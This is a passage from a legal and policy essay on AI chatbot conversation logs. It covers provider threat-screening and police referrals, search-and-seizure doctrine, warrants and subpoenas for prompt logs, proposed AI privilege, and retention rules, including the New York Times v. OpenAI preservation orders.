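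The right threshold therefore depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. A provider can show a crisis line to 50,000 innocent people and do little harm, but it should not send the police to them. OpenAI's new measures follow this logic by ending a chat or pausing an account well before a referral. Even these milder steps can harm users, for example by cutting off the only conversation a person in distress is willing to have or by making a crime novelist lose an afternoon's work.

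Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told reporters that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist from a scientist or a real plotter, and that a credible threat shows only in patterns across several sessions. That is plausible, but better accuracy would then require the software to examine more of what everybody writes.

OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter, or about 800 a year, are closest to the 980 referrals of the strict setting. But nobody knows how many ChatGPT users are planning violence, and OpenAI hasn't said what the police found, so we can't conclude that half of its referrals are correct. The most useful number OpenAI could put in its first safety report is the share of referrals in which officers confirmed a real danger.

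### When a company searches for the state

In the United States, a duty to search users' chats creates a constitutional problem that a duty to report mostly avoids. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies. If OpenAI chooses to read a user's chats and sends the police what it finds, the user can't have the evidence excluded on the ground that OpenAI had no warrant. But a company that searches because the government tells it to may be acting as the government's agent, in which case the Amendment applies.

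The Supreme Court explained the principle in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and allowed other tests. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had done so much to encourage them. But it upheld both kinds because their purpose was to keep trains safe rather than to collect evidence for prosecutions.

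A law that ordered providers to scan every conversation for violent plans would be harder to defend, because its purpose would be to alert the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to push the women into treatment, but the Supreme Court held that testing them without their consent was unconstitutional because the immediate aim was to produce evidence for law enforcement. If courts applied this reasoning to chatbots, they could exclude the conversation and any evidence it led to, and some violent users might go free.

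The first defendants to make the argument might still lose. Under *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), courts can admit evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a statute, even if a court later strikes the statute down. That later ruling would benefit subsequent defendants.

*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how the problem can arise even without a duty to search. AOL's software stopped an email because one of its four attached images matched a known illegal picture. AOL sent the email to NCMEC without opening it, and an NCMEC analyst opened it and viewed all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote that although NCMEC is formally a private charity, it was a governmental body or at least the government's agent, because federal statutes give it special duties and powers. The analyst had also examined more than AOL had, so hers was a new search by the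 government. The courts still admitted the evidence later because the analyst had acted in good faith.

Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open files that software has matched but no employee has opened. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), one court ruled that an officer could open such files without a warrant because Google's match made their contents virtually certain. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another court overturned a conviction on similar facts because nobody at Google had looked at the defendant's files before the officer did.

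This disagreement matters less for chatbots, because prosecutors would struggle under either approach. A match with a known image is almost never wrong, but nearly all the software's flags in the screening example are wrong. If a classifier has scored a conversation as threatening but no employee has read it, an officer who opens it learns a great deal that the provider did not know. A provider that wants its referrals to hold up in court should therefore have an employee read the relevant messages first and send the police only those. The police may still need a warrant for the rest of the log.

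The reporting duty has survived a court challenge. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the defendant argued that section 2258A had made Yahoo and Facebook government agents when they investigated and reported him. The federal appeals court that covers California disagreed, because the statute requires companies to report what they know but does not require them to search. The companies also had their own business reasons to keep child abusers off their services. OpenAI could argue that it has similar reasons to keep out people planning murder. Its position would weaken if Congress passed a law that was worded only as a reporting duty but fined companies for missing threats they should have found, because companies could then avoid fines only by searching.

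Informal cooperation carries a similar risk. OpenAI's direct line to the police is unlikely to cause problems as long as the company decides what to send. But if officers asked its reviewers to go through a named person's chats, the reviewers would be searching on the officers' behalf.

Canadian law draws much the same distinction. In *R v Buhay* (2003), security guards at a bus station opened a rented locker, found marijuana and called the police. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the guards were not agents of the state, but that the police should have obtained a warrant before opening the locker again, and it excluded the evidence. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a constitutional review of the bill, lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill engages. The clause requiring chatbots to detect an intention to harm others and pass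 the user on to a crisis service is an obvious candidate for a challenge, particularly if that service turns out to be the police.

### Should providers have to report credible threats?

The best argument for a duty to report is that the provider and the police often each hold evidence the other lacks. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had the posts and the police knew the household, but neither had the other's information. A reviewer who sees only text will reasonably dismiss many conversations that would alarm an officer who can see the household's history.

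Supporters also object to letting a private company decide. OpenAI wrote its own threshold, changed it before telling the public, and could change it again. A legislature would have to set the standard openly and apply it to every provider, including those that have published nothing. Van Dort argues that a statute would also relieve companies of a decision they are badly placed to make. Lior adds that software companies owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients, so a duty to disclose would conflict with fewer existing promises. That is true under current law, but many people confide in a chatbot much as they would in a therapist, and their weak legal protection is a poor reason to reduce it further.

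Opponents can point to the screening example, in which most of the people reported have done nothing. They can also argue that a reporting law, like a law against the prompts themselves, could deter people from describing violent urges they want help resisting, which would remove a chance to prevent violence. Nobody has measured how often this would happen. Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer whom Kitson quotes, argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Her objection applies more strongly to a duty to monitor than to a duty to report.

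Penalties could make the errors worse. If a provider pays a large fine for staying silent and nothing for a mistaken report, its lawyers will tell it to report whenever in doubt. A provider could also respond by monitoring less, because a duty to report only what it knows about gives it more reason not to look. Lior doubts that courts would tolerate this, but the doctrine of willful blindness is only a partial remedy.

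The effect of a reporting duty depends largely on what triggers it. Van Dort would require providers to send a tipline any conversation their algorithms flag as a serious threat, and experts there would decide what to pass to the police. Lior proposes a narrow duty that also depends on automated flags. On the invented figures, either rule could cover a million innocent people a year. The tipline's experts would be better judges than a provider's staff, but a tipline with NCMEC's legal status would probably count as part of the government. Under *Wilson*, it might then need a warrant to read any conversation that the provider's employees had not already opened.

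The duty would be safer if it started only after an employee had read the conversation and concluded that the user probably intends to kill or seriously injure someone. The tipline could then check a few thousand cases against police records. If it kept 90% of the 720 correct referrals and 10% of the 5,000 mistaken ones, officers would receive 648 real cases and 500 mistaken ones, so more than half would be real, compared with one in eight before. Congress could also protect providers that report in good faith, as it already does for the CyberTipline, and extend the protection to reasonable decisions not to report.

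A duty this narrow would mostly require what OpenAI says it already does, so it would mainly affect providers with lower standards. It probably would not have covered the posts of June 2025, because OpenAI decided they showed no credible and imminent plan, and Van Dort concedes that a reporting law might not resolve such a case. A standard of reasonable suspicion, like the European one, might have covered them, but it would also cover many people who describe violence and never commit it. By the table's figures, moving from the strict to the middle setting means reporting about 19 such people for every additional person who is planning an attack.

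## How police and litigants obtain prompt logs

In the Palisades, Florida and Seoul cases, investigators sought the chats after people had died, without waiting for a provider to report anyone. Police can take a prompt log from the user's device or demand it from the provider, and parties to a civil suit can request it from each other. These routes differ in how much the person seeking the log must show and in whether the user finds out.

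### The user's own devices

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even one they lawfully took during an arrest. To get a warrant, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and must describe what they want to search and seize. The owner normally finds out at once, because federal agents must leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt for what they take.

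Judge Rakoff (2026) describes a search of this kind in *United States v. Heppner*. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty. FBI agents searched his home in November 2025 and seized material that included about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, so they got the chats without asking Anthropic for anything.

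Police who have a suspect's device may still need the provider's copy of a chat, which can remain even if the user has deleted the chat. The device may also be locked, and American courts disagree about whether the right against self-incrimination lets a suspect refuse to reveal a passcode.

### Warrants, subpoenas and emergencies

The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how the authorities get customers' records from communications and cloud-storage companies. A subpoena, which prosecutors can usually issue without showing probable cause, is enough for basic account details such as a name. For more detailed records, a judge must find specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant to an investigation. The Act sometimes allows the authorities to get even the content of messages without a warrant. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held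 that the Constitution protects emails stored with an internet provider, and large companies have since generally insisted on a warrant for content.

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) similarly lets American authorities obtain account data with a subpoena or court order, but requires a warrant or its equivalent for prompts and answers. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, such as a risk that the notice would endanger someone. If a judge orders the company to keep quiet, for example because a suspect might destroy evidence, it tells the user once the order expires, so some suspects will hear about the warrant only after their arrest.

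Police outside the United States may have to wait longer. OpenAI sometimes complies with a foreign order directly if that is consistent with American law. Otherwise the police must go through a treaty or another arrangement between governments. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which requires Irish police to have an order authorised by a judge.

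In an emergency, police can ask OpenAI for data without going to a judge. They must explain the danger, why they have no time to get a warrant or subpoena, and how the data would help. OpenAI then decides whether to disclose it, and may choose not to notify the user. The company appears to be strict, as it disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025.

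The figures below come from the late 2024 and late 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, OpenAI's published 2026 counts, and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*. Numbers in brackets show how many requests led to disclosure, where the companies reported this.

| Provider and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
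| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, but 146 in half a year is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The table also leaves out many of the logs that reach the police, including logs that officers find by searching phones and those that OpenAI refers on its own initiative. It also excludes national-security demands, which companies may report only in wide ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249.

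### Civil suits and the Stored Communications Act

A person in a civil suit can usually get an opponent's chats by asking the opponent for them. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side must hand over relevant documents within its possession, custody or control, and the side requesting them doesn't have to show probable cause. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that a user who can log in and export a chat history has control of it. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), for example, a judge required the city to authorise the release of text messages that a pager company was storing for it. A user always knows about the request, because he has to produce the chats himself. If he deletes them first, a court can punish him for destroying evidence.

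Civil litigants have a harder time getting chats from the provider than from the opposing party. The Stored Communications Act bars the companies it covers from disclosing the content of customers' communications, and its exceptions don't include civil subpoenas. In its instructions for civil litigants, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before disclosing their data, where this is legally possible and appropriate. It adds that it may refuse to produce an opposing party's data until the litigant has tried to get it from that party.

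It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that let people send or receive electronic communications and services that store or process data for the public. According to an article in Colorado Lawyer, a chatbot may well be both, because it transmits prompts over the internet and keeps a history of them. The article compares chatbots with Facebook and MySpace, whose private messages a federal judge held to be protected in *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010).

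But a Facebook message passes through Facebook to another person, whereas a prompt goes only to OpenAI's own model. OpenAI may therefore be the prompt's recipient, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. A chatbot fits the second category better, since it processes what its customers send. However, the Act protects that data only if the company isn't authorised to look at it for purposes other than storage or processing. OpenAI reads some flagged chats to enforce its rules and trains its models on many consumer chats. A California appeals court relied on this limit in a 2024 ruling against Snap and Meta, although the state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision.

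If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, a divorcing husband could subpoena his wife's chats directly from OpenAI. The company could also give the police a log even without an emergency, unless another law or its own privacy promises prevented it.

When an AI provider is sued, its users' chats can become evidence in a dispute that doesn't involve them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to give them 20 million ChatGPT logs. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she reasoned that even logs unrelated to the publishers' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. She relied on three privacy safeguards: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order limited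 how the publishers could use the logs.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that disclosure on this scale was "irreconcilable" with the rule that discovery must be proportionate. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he contrasted ChatGPT users with people whose phone calls had been wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications". None of the three safeguards involved telling users that their chats were in the sample. Removing names also gives limited protection to a user who has mentioned her job, her street and her divorce in her chats.

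### The Tumbler Ridge sealing order

The American public generally has a right to read court records, so a party that wants to keep them secret must usually give compelling reasons. OpenAI and Sam Altman gave three reasons for sealing the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all of them on 3 December 2026, as The Canadian Press reports.

They first cited British Columbia's privacy law. Corley found the reference vague and noted that more than a month after the requests were filed, nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest. They also cited the RCMP's continuing investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the provincial government opposed it. Finally, they cited the Stored Communications Act, but Corley said they had not shown that it applied to ChatGPT. She added that a blanket request was especially inappropriate because the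 media had already published many of the chats.

Corley's comment on the Act leaves other judges free to decide that it covers chatbots, because she ruled only that OpenAI had failed to prove that it does. If they agree with her instead, OpenAI will lose its best argument for refusing civil subpoenas.

The plaintiffs themselves had asked to redact the passages on weapons and explosives, which stay secret for now. Corley refused their other request, to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor are a central issue in the suits. Jesse Van Rootselaar was dead and could not object to the release, so the order is a poor guide to how a court would treat a living user's chats.

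### From bank records to Chatrie

OpenAI could drop its policy of requiring a warrant, and Congress could amend the Stored Communications Act. The Fourth Amendment would give users more lasting protection, but the third-party doctrine has been an obstacle. It holds that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to a customer's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the numbers a person dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). On a strict reading, the doctrine also covers prompts, because users choose to send them to a company.

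In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to seven days of location records from a mobile-phone carrier. Those records revealed far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and people hardly choose to share them, because they need a phone for ordinary life.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended that reasoning. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to report phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. Officers chose nine of them to examine further, then had Google name three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service and that two hours of data were too little to count as a search.

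The Court rejected both arguments on 29 June 2026. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) gives the vote as 6–3, with Justice Elena Kagan writing for five of the six. Chatrie may still lose. The justices decided only that the police had carried out a search, and left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid and, if it was not, whether prosecutors can use the evidence anyway because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

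Much of Kagan's opinion would also apply to chatbots. She compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers. She wrote that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not her reasoning, asked whether the Court meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial".

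Prosecutors can reply that *Chatrie* was about location, and that Kagan discussed emails only as a comparison. They can add that she stressed people don't share their location in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it, while a chatbot user does want OpenAI's model to read his prompt. But he usually doesn't expect an employee to read the conversation, just as a Gmail user relies on Google's software to deliver a message without inviting Google's staff to read it. Courts will probably find the Gmail comparison more persuasive than the prosecutors' argument. Judge Stein's remark about voluntary submission is weak evidence to the contrary, because he made it before *Chatrie* and in a dispute about civil discovery.

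Canada has never adopted the third-party doctrine. In *R v Spencer* (2014), its Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they asked an internet company for the name and address linked to a customer's connection.

### Finding whoever typed the words

In a reverse keyword search, police look for the people who typed particular words, rather than for what a known suspect typed, as they would with an ordinary warrant. Police have used this method with search engines, and state courts disagree about it.

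In 2020 arsonists set fire to a Denver house, killing five people. Police had no suspects, so they got a warrant requiring Google to identify accounts that had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. The results led them to three teenagers. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's highest court held that the state constitution protects a person's search history. It assumed that the warrant was defective for lack of probable cause about any particular person, but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

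Pennsylvania's highest court was less protective in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which police investigating a rape asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address. According to the lawyer Fallon, the court held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. That view is hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*, so the decision may not survive a new challenge.

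Police could ask a chatbot provider for the same kind of search, but its usefulness would depend on how many people had asked about the same thing. In an invented example, three people asked a chatbot about an address in the two weeks before a fire there, and 30,000 asked about a certain poison in the month before a death. Even if the culprit is on each list, a person picked at random has a one in three chance of being the arsonist but only a one in 30,000 chance of being the poisoner. The second search would give police the names of thousands of people who had nothing to do with the death, such as students, novelists and worried spouses.

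A language model could search for an idea as well as an exact phrase. To find everyone who had discussed burning down a house over a grudge, a provider would have to run the model over all its stored conversations, and it could give the police someone's name because the model misclassified a joke.

OpenAI requires government requests to identify the account unambiguously, which a reverse search can't do. The policy suggests that OpenAI would contest such a search, although a company policy is no defence against a valid court order. Mass searches of its chats seem to have been rare. In late 2025, the 62 requests that led OpenAI to disclose content involved 84 accounts.

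In a 2025 case, Department of Homeland Security agents pursuing the suspected administrator of a child-abuse website already had some of his prompts before they went to OpenAI. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, which relies on Forbes reporting, describes the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the results. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from *Star Trek*. The agent didn't need a warrant to learn this, because people who confide in someone take the risk that the listener works for the police.

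The agents believed they already knew who the man was from his remarks about his weight, the places he had lived and his work for a military base. The prompts had no apparent connection with the alleged crimes, but OpenAI's records could help to prove his identity. If his account contained the same odd question about Sherlock Holmes, he would struggle to deny that he was the person on the website.

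### Heppner's chats and the proposed AI privilege

A legal privilege lets people withhold certain communications, such as confidential discussions with a lawyer, even if they are relevant and the police have a valid warrant. Bradley Heppner claimed privilege over the 31 Claude documents that the FBI had taken from his home. He had written them with Claude to work out possible defences after learning that he was the target of the investigation, and later shared them with his lawyers. Prosecutors agreed not to read them until the judge ruled.

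Rakoff ruled against Heppner in February 2026 and gave three reasons why attorney–client privilege didn't apply. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, which Claude disclaims giving. Rakoff thought the third point was a closer question, and suggested the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make the documents privileged.

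The first reason was enough to decide the issue. The second is more doubtful, because email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages to the authorities, yet clients don't lose the privilege by writing to their lawyers through Gmail.

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument, holding that the doctrine's purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking and that Heppner had acted on his own.

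A federal magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, reached a different result that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026). The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had used a consumer AI tool to prepare her case. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* explains that the court treated the results as work product and held that she had not waived that protection by using the tool.

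The two rulings are partly compatible. Someone without a lawyer has to do a lawyer's work, and the civil rule expressly covers documents that a party prepares. Work product generally stays protected unless the person discloses it to an opponent or makes such disclosure likely, whereas telling almost any outsider can be enough to lose attorney–client privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* argues that Rakoff seems to have been right about privilege. Lawyers' own prompts have more protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), described by Colorado Lawyer, a judge held that the plaintiffs' lawyers' prompts revealed their thinking and were protected, except for those they had used in the complaint.

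Sam Altman has suggested a much broader "AI privilege", which would treat conversations with a chatbot more like those with a lawyer or therapist. Supporters can point to *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy because patients need to speak freely. Many people who confide in a chatbot have the same need, and some can't afford a therapist.

The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, objects that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship". A lawyer or therapist owes duties to the client and can lose their licence for breaking them, but a chatbot has no such duties or licence. OpenAI would also have a conflict of interest if it could claim the privilege itself, because its logs can be evidence against it, as they are in the Tumbler Ridge suits, and the privilege would help it hide its own mistakes. Lawmakers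 could avoid that by letting only the user claim the privilege.

Attorney–client privilege has an exception for clients who want help with a future crime, so an AI privilege modelled on it would not protect users who want the same. A judge might have to read the chat privately to decide whether the exception applied. The privilege would mainly protect people who ask about something they have already done, such as the 19-year-old vandal who asked ChatGPT whether he would go to jail. He could have asked a lawyer the same question in confidence, and prosecutors would then have had to prove the vandalism without his confession.

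## How long to keep logs: evidence against privacy

A warrant or subpoena can't recover a log that the provider has deleted. In the Tumbler Ridge case, about eight months passed between the posts that OpenAI's software flagged and the shooting. If the company had wiped the banned account after 30 days, the families would now be suing over messages that nobody could read. But a provider can't tell months in advance which users' logs will become evidence, so a rule long enough to cover such cases would also keep a vast number of other people's conversations about illness, debt and divorce.

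### What the companies keep

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish retention periods for personal accounts. Google last updated its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers the Gemini chatbot, on 26 October 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic pages are undated but were current in late 2026.

| Record | ChatGPT (late 2026) | Claude (late 2026) | Gemini (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
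| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No period in the notice |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (business accounts) | 72 hours |
| Flagged chat | Longer if security requires it, with no stated limit | Up to 2 years | Longer if security requires it, with no stated limit |
| Safety score | No stated period | Up to 7 years | No stated period |
| Chat read by a human reviewer | No separate period | No separate period | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes it |

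Some of the longer retention periods produce less evidence than their length suggests. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, so police who have only a suspect's name may be unable to find that copy. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) introduced a five-year period for users who let the company train on their chats. Anthropic stores those copies without identifying details, so they are poor evidence against anyone unless the text itself identifies the writer.

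A user who deletes a ChatGPT conversation can't get it back, even by asking support staff. But OpenAI warns that deleting a conversation doesn't delete a file that the user has saved separately.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a default of 30 days for businesses that build on Claude, with the same longer periods for flagged material as on personal accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI moved in opposite directions on zero data retention in 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June, says the company keeps all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, regardless of earlier agreements with customers. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse, such as a spying or extortion campaign, can be detected only by looking across many requests. Employees can't read the stored text by default, but a small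 group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) says that some risks appear only across several requests, but OpenAI still promises to store nothing readable. Its software looks for patterns while the text stays on the customer's computers, or at OpenAI under an encryption key that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but never the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that early customers were testing the system. The system is for businesses and does not cover people who confide in ChatGPT on their phones.

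### Whom a log helps

Stored logs most obviously help prosecutors, as in the Seoul poisoning case, where the log may show that the suspect had read a warning. An innocent suspect may need a log even more, because he can't send officers out to look for other evidence. In 2009 New York prosecutors dropped a robbery charge against Rodney Bradford, a teenager, after Facebook's records supported his alibi by showing a post from his account, made at his father's home in Harlem at about the time of the robbery in Brooklyn. An hour of conversation with a chatbot would be a better alibi than one post, though the suspect would still have to show that he was the one typing.

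American law gives a defendant little help once evidence that might have cleared him is gone. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate a victim's clothing, which ruined it for testing. The Supreme Court let Larry Youngblood's conviction stand because the police had not acted in bad faith. In 2000 a newer DNA test cleared him. A private company that deletes a chat on schedule owes a defendant even less than the police did. A defendant also can't always get the logs that survive. Police can get a warrant for another person's chats. But if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a defendant who suspects that somebody else planned the crime can't subpoena that person's chats from the provider.

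Victims who sue a provider need its logs to show what its software processed and what its staff could have read. The provider may need them just as much. For example, OpenAI could not say how often ChatGPT refused Jesse Van Rootselaar's requests if the company had not kept the chats.

How long a log must be kept depends on how soon somebody asks for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a deleted chat would be useful evidence in 100 cases, and that police or lawyers ask for it within 30 days in 60 of them, within six months in 85, and within two years in 95.

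| How long the provider keeps deleted chats | Useful logs that survive | Deleted chats in storage, compared with the 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 1 |
| 6 months | 85 | 6 times as many |
| 2 years | 95 | 24 times as many |

Suppose that extending storage from 30 days to six months preserves five more useful logs for each extra month, and that extending it from six months to two years preserves about one more for every two extra months. The real figures are unknown, but the benefit probably does shrink as storage gets longer, because police investigate most serious crimes soon after they happen. Civil suits come later, but a lawyer's letter can stop the logs from being deleted.

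### What storage risks

In 2020 a hacker who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, blackmailed its patients one by one, threatening to publish what they had told their therapists. Chat logs contain similar confessions from far more people. In a much smaller leak in March 2023, a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Keeping logs longer increases the amount that a single theft can expose, though it doesn't make a theft more likely on any given day.

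Employees can misuse records too. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up information about the kingdom's critics and accepted payment and an expensive watch. Anthropic records who opens a conversation, which is a sensible precaution against such spying, although it works mainly by making the spy easier to catch afterwards.

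Police can also obtain stored chats to investigate crimes that nobody considered when the company chose its retention period. In Nebraska in 2022, police used a warrant to obtain Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and both later served time. A company may keep logs because of school shootings, but it can't limit valid warrants to those cases.

Fear of such uses may stop people from asking about their health or their legal position. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when the press reported mass surveillance by the American government. This is decent evidence that people avoid lawful reading when they think somebody is watching, but weaker evidence about the effect of retention periods, because most users never look them up. Extending retention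 from 30 days to six months might deter almost nobody until a frightening case reached the news.

Some of the people described in chat logs have never used a chatbot. The woman suing in *Doe v. OpenAI* says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write reports on her mental health. She has no account from which to delete the reports, and she may not know what else he typed.

### The New York Times case

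The longest fight over stored chats is about copyright. Newspapers and authors suing OpenAI for infringement want to show how often ChatGPT reproduces their work, and the logs are the best evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but she asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had told it to delete. OpenAI answered that this would conflict with users' wishes and many countries' privacy laws.

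On 13 May, Wang's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because a privacy law required it. OpenAI's objection of 3 June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and said it disregarded the privacy decisions of hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free and paid personal versions of ChatGPT, the Team version and most API traffic, but not large organisations' accounts or customers whose chats OpenAI never stored.

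Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have been infringing copyright. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about a suspect who deletes a conversation, but the deletion would be weak evidence of guilt, since people also delete chats out of embarrassment or because they share a laptop with a partner.

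The two sides then agreed to end the order. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court approved the agreement on 9 October, ending the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and had to keep preserving data for selected accounts.

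OpenAI therefore still had some chats from April to September 2025 that users believed were deleted. It says only a small legal and security team can access them, and only to meet legal obligations. A search warrant arguably creates such an obligation, so a chat that someone deleted in June 2025 could in principle be used as evidence in a prosecution much later. Van Rootselaar's first flagged posts date from the same month, and the copyright order would have required OpenAI to keep them even if she had deleted them.

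The 20 million chats that OpenAI later handed over were part of a separate dispute, though Malkin treats the two orders as one. The publishers had asked for 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, then tried to supply only those involving the plaintiffs' works, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein agreed that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

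The first delivery, on 15 December 2025, was almost worthless. The publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026) in court, say that OpenAI's software had made more than 19 billion redactions, or about a thousand per chat, and that Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. Removing every detail that might identify a person also removes much of what makes a conversation worth reading. Such a log would be even less useful to a criminal court, which needs to know who was typing.

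*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November 2026 that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful.

### When deletion has to stop

A company may delete records on a regular schedule even if it wants to be rid of them. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), which overturned the conviction of Enron's auditor for destroying documents, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that businesses commonly adopt such schedules partly to keep information from others, including the government. But once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must suspend routine deletion of anything relevant, a rule that lawyers usually trace to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003). This duty applies even before a formal complaint, for example when a victim's lawyer sends a letter or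 the company finds a mass shooter's account in its files.

The duty to preserve evidence covers only what is relevant. In a suit over a shooting, that mostly means one person's accounts and the messages in which staff discussed them. In the copyright case, almost any of billions of chats might have contained a newspaper article, which is why Wang's order was so broad. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could still ask for more than one user's logs. To prove that OpenAI's leaders routinely overruled their reviewers, they would need records of other flagged users, who had nothing to do with the shooting.

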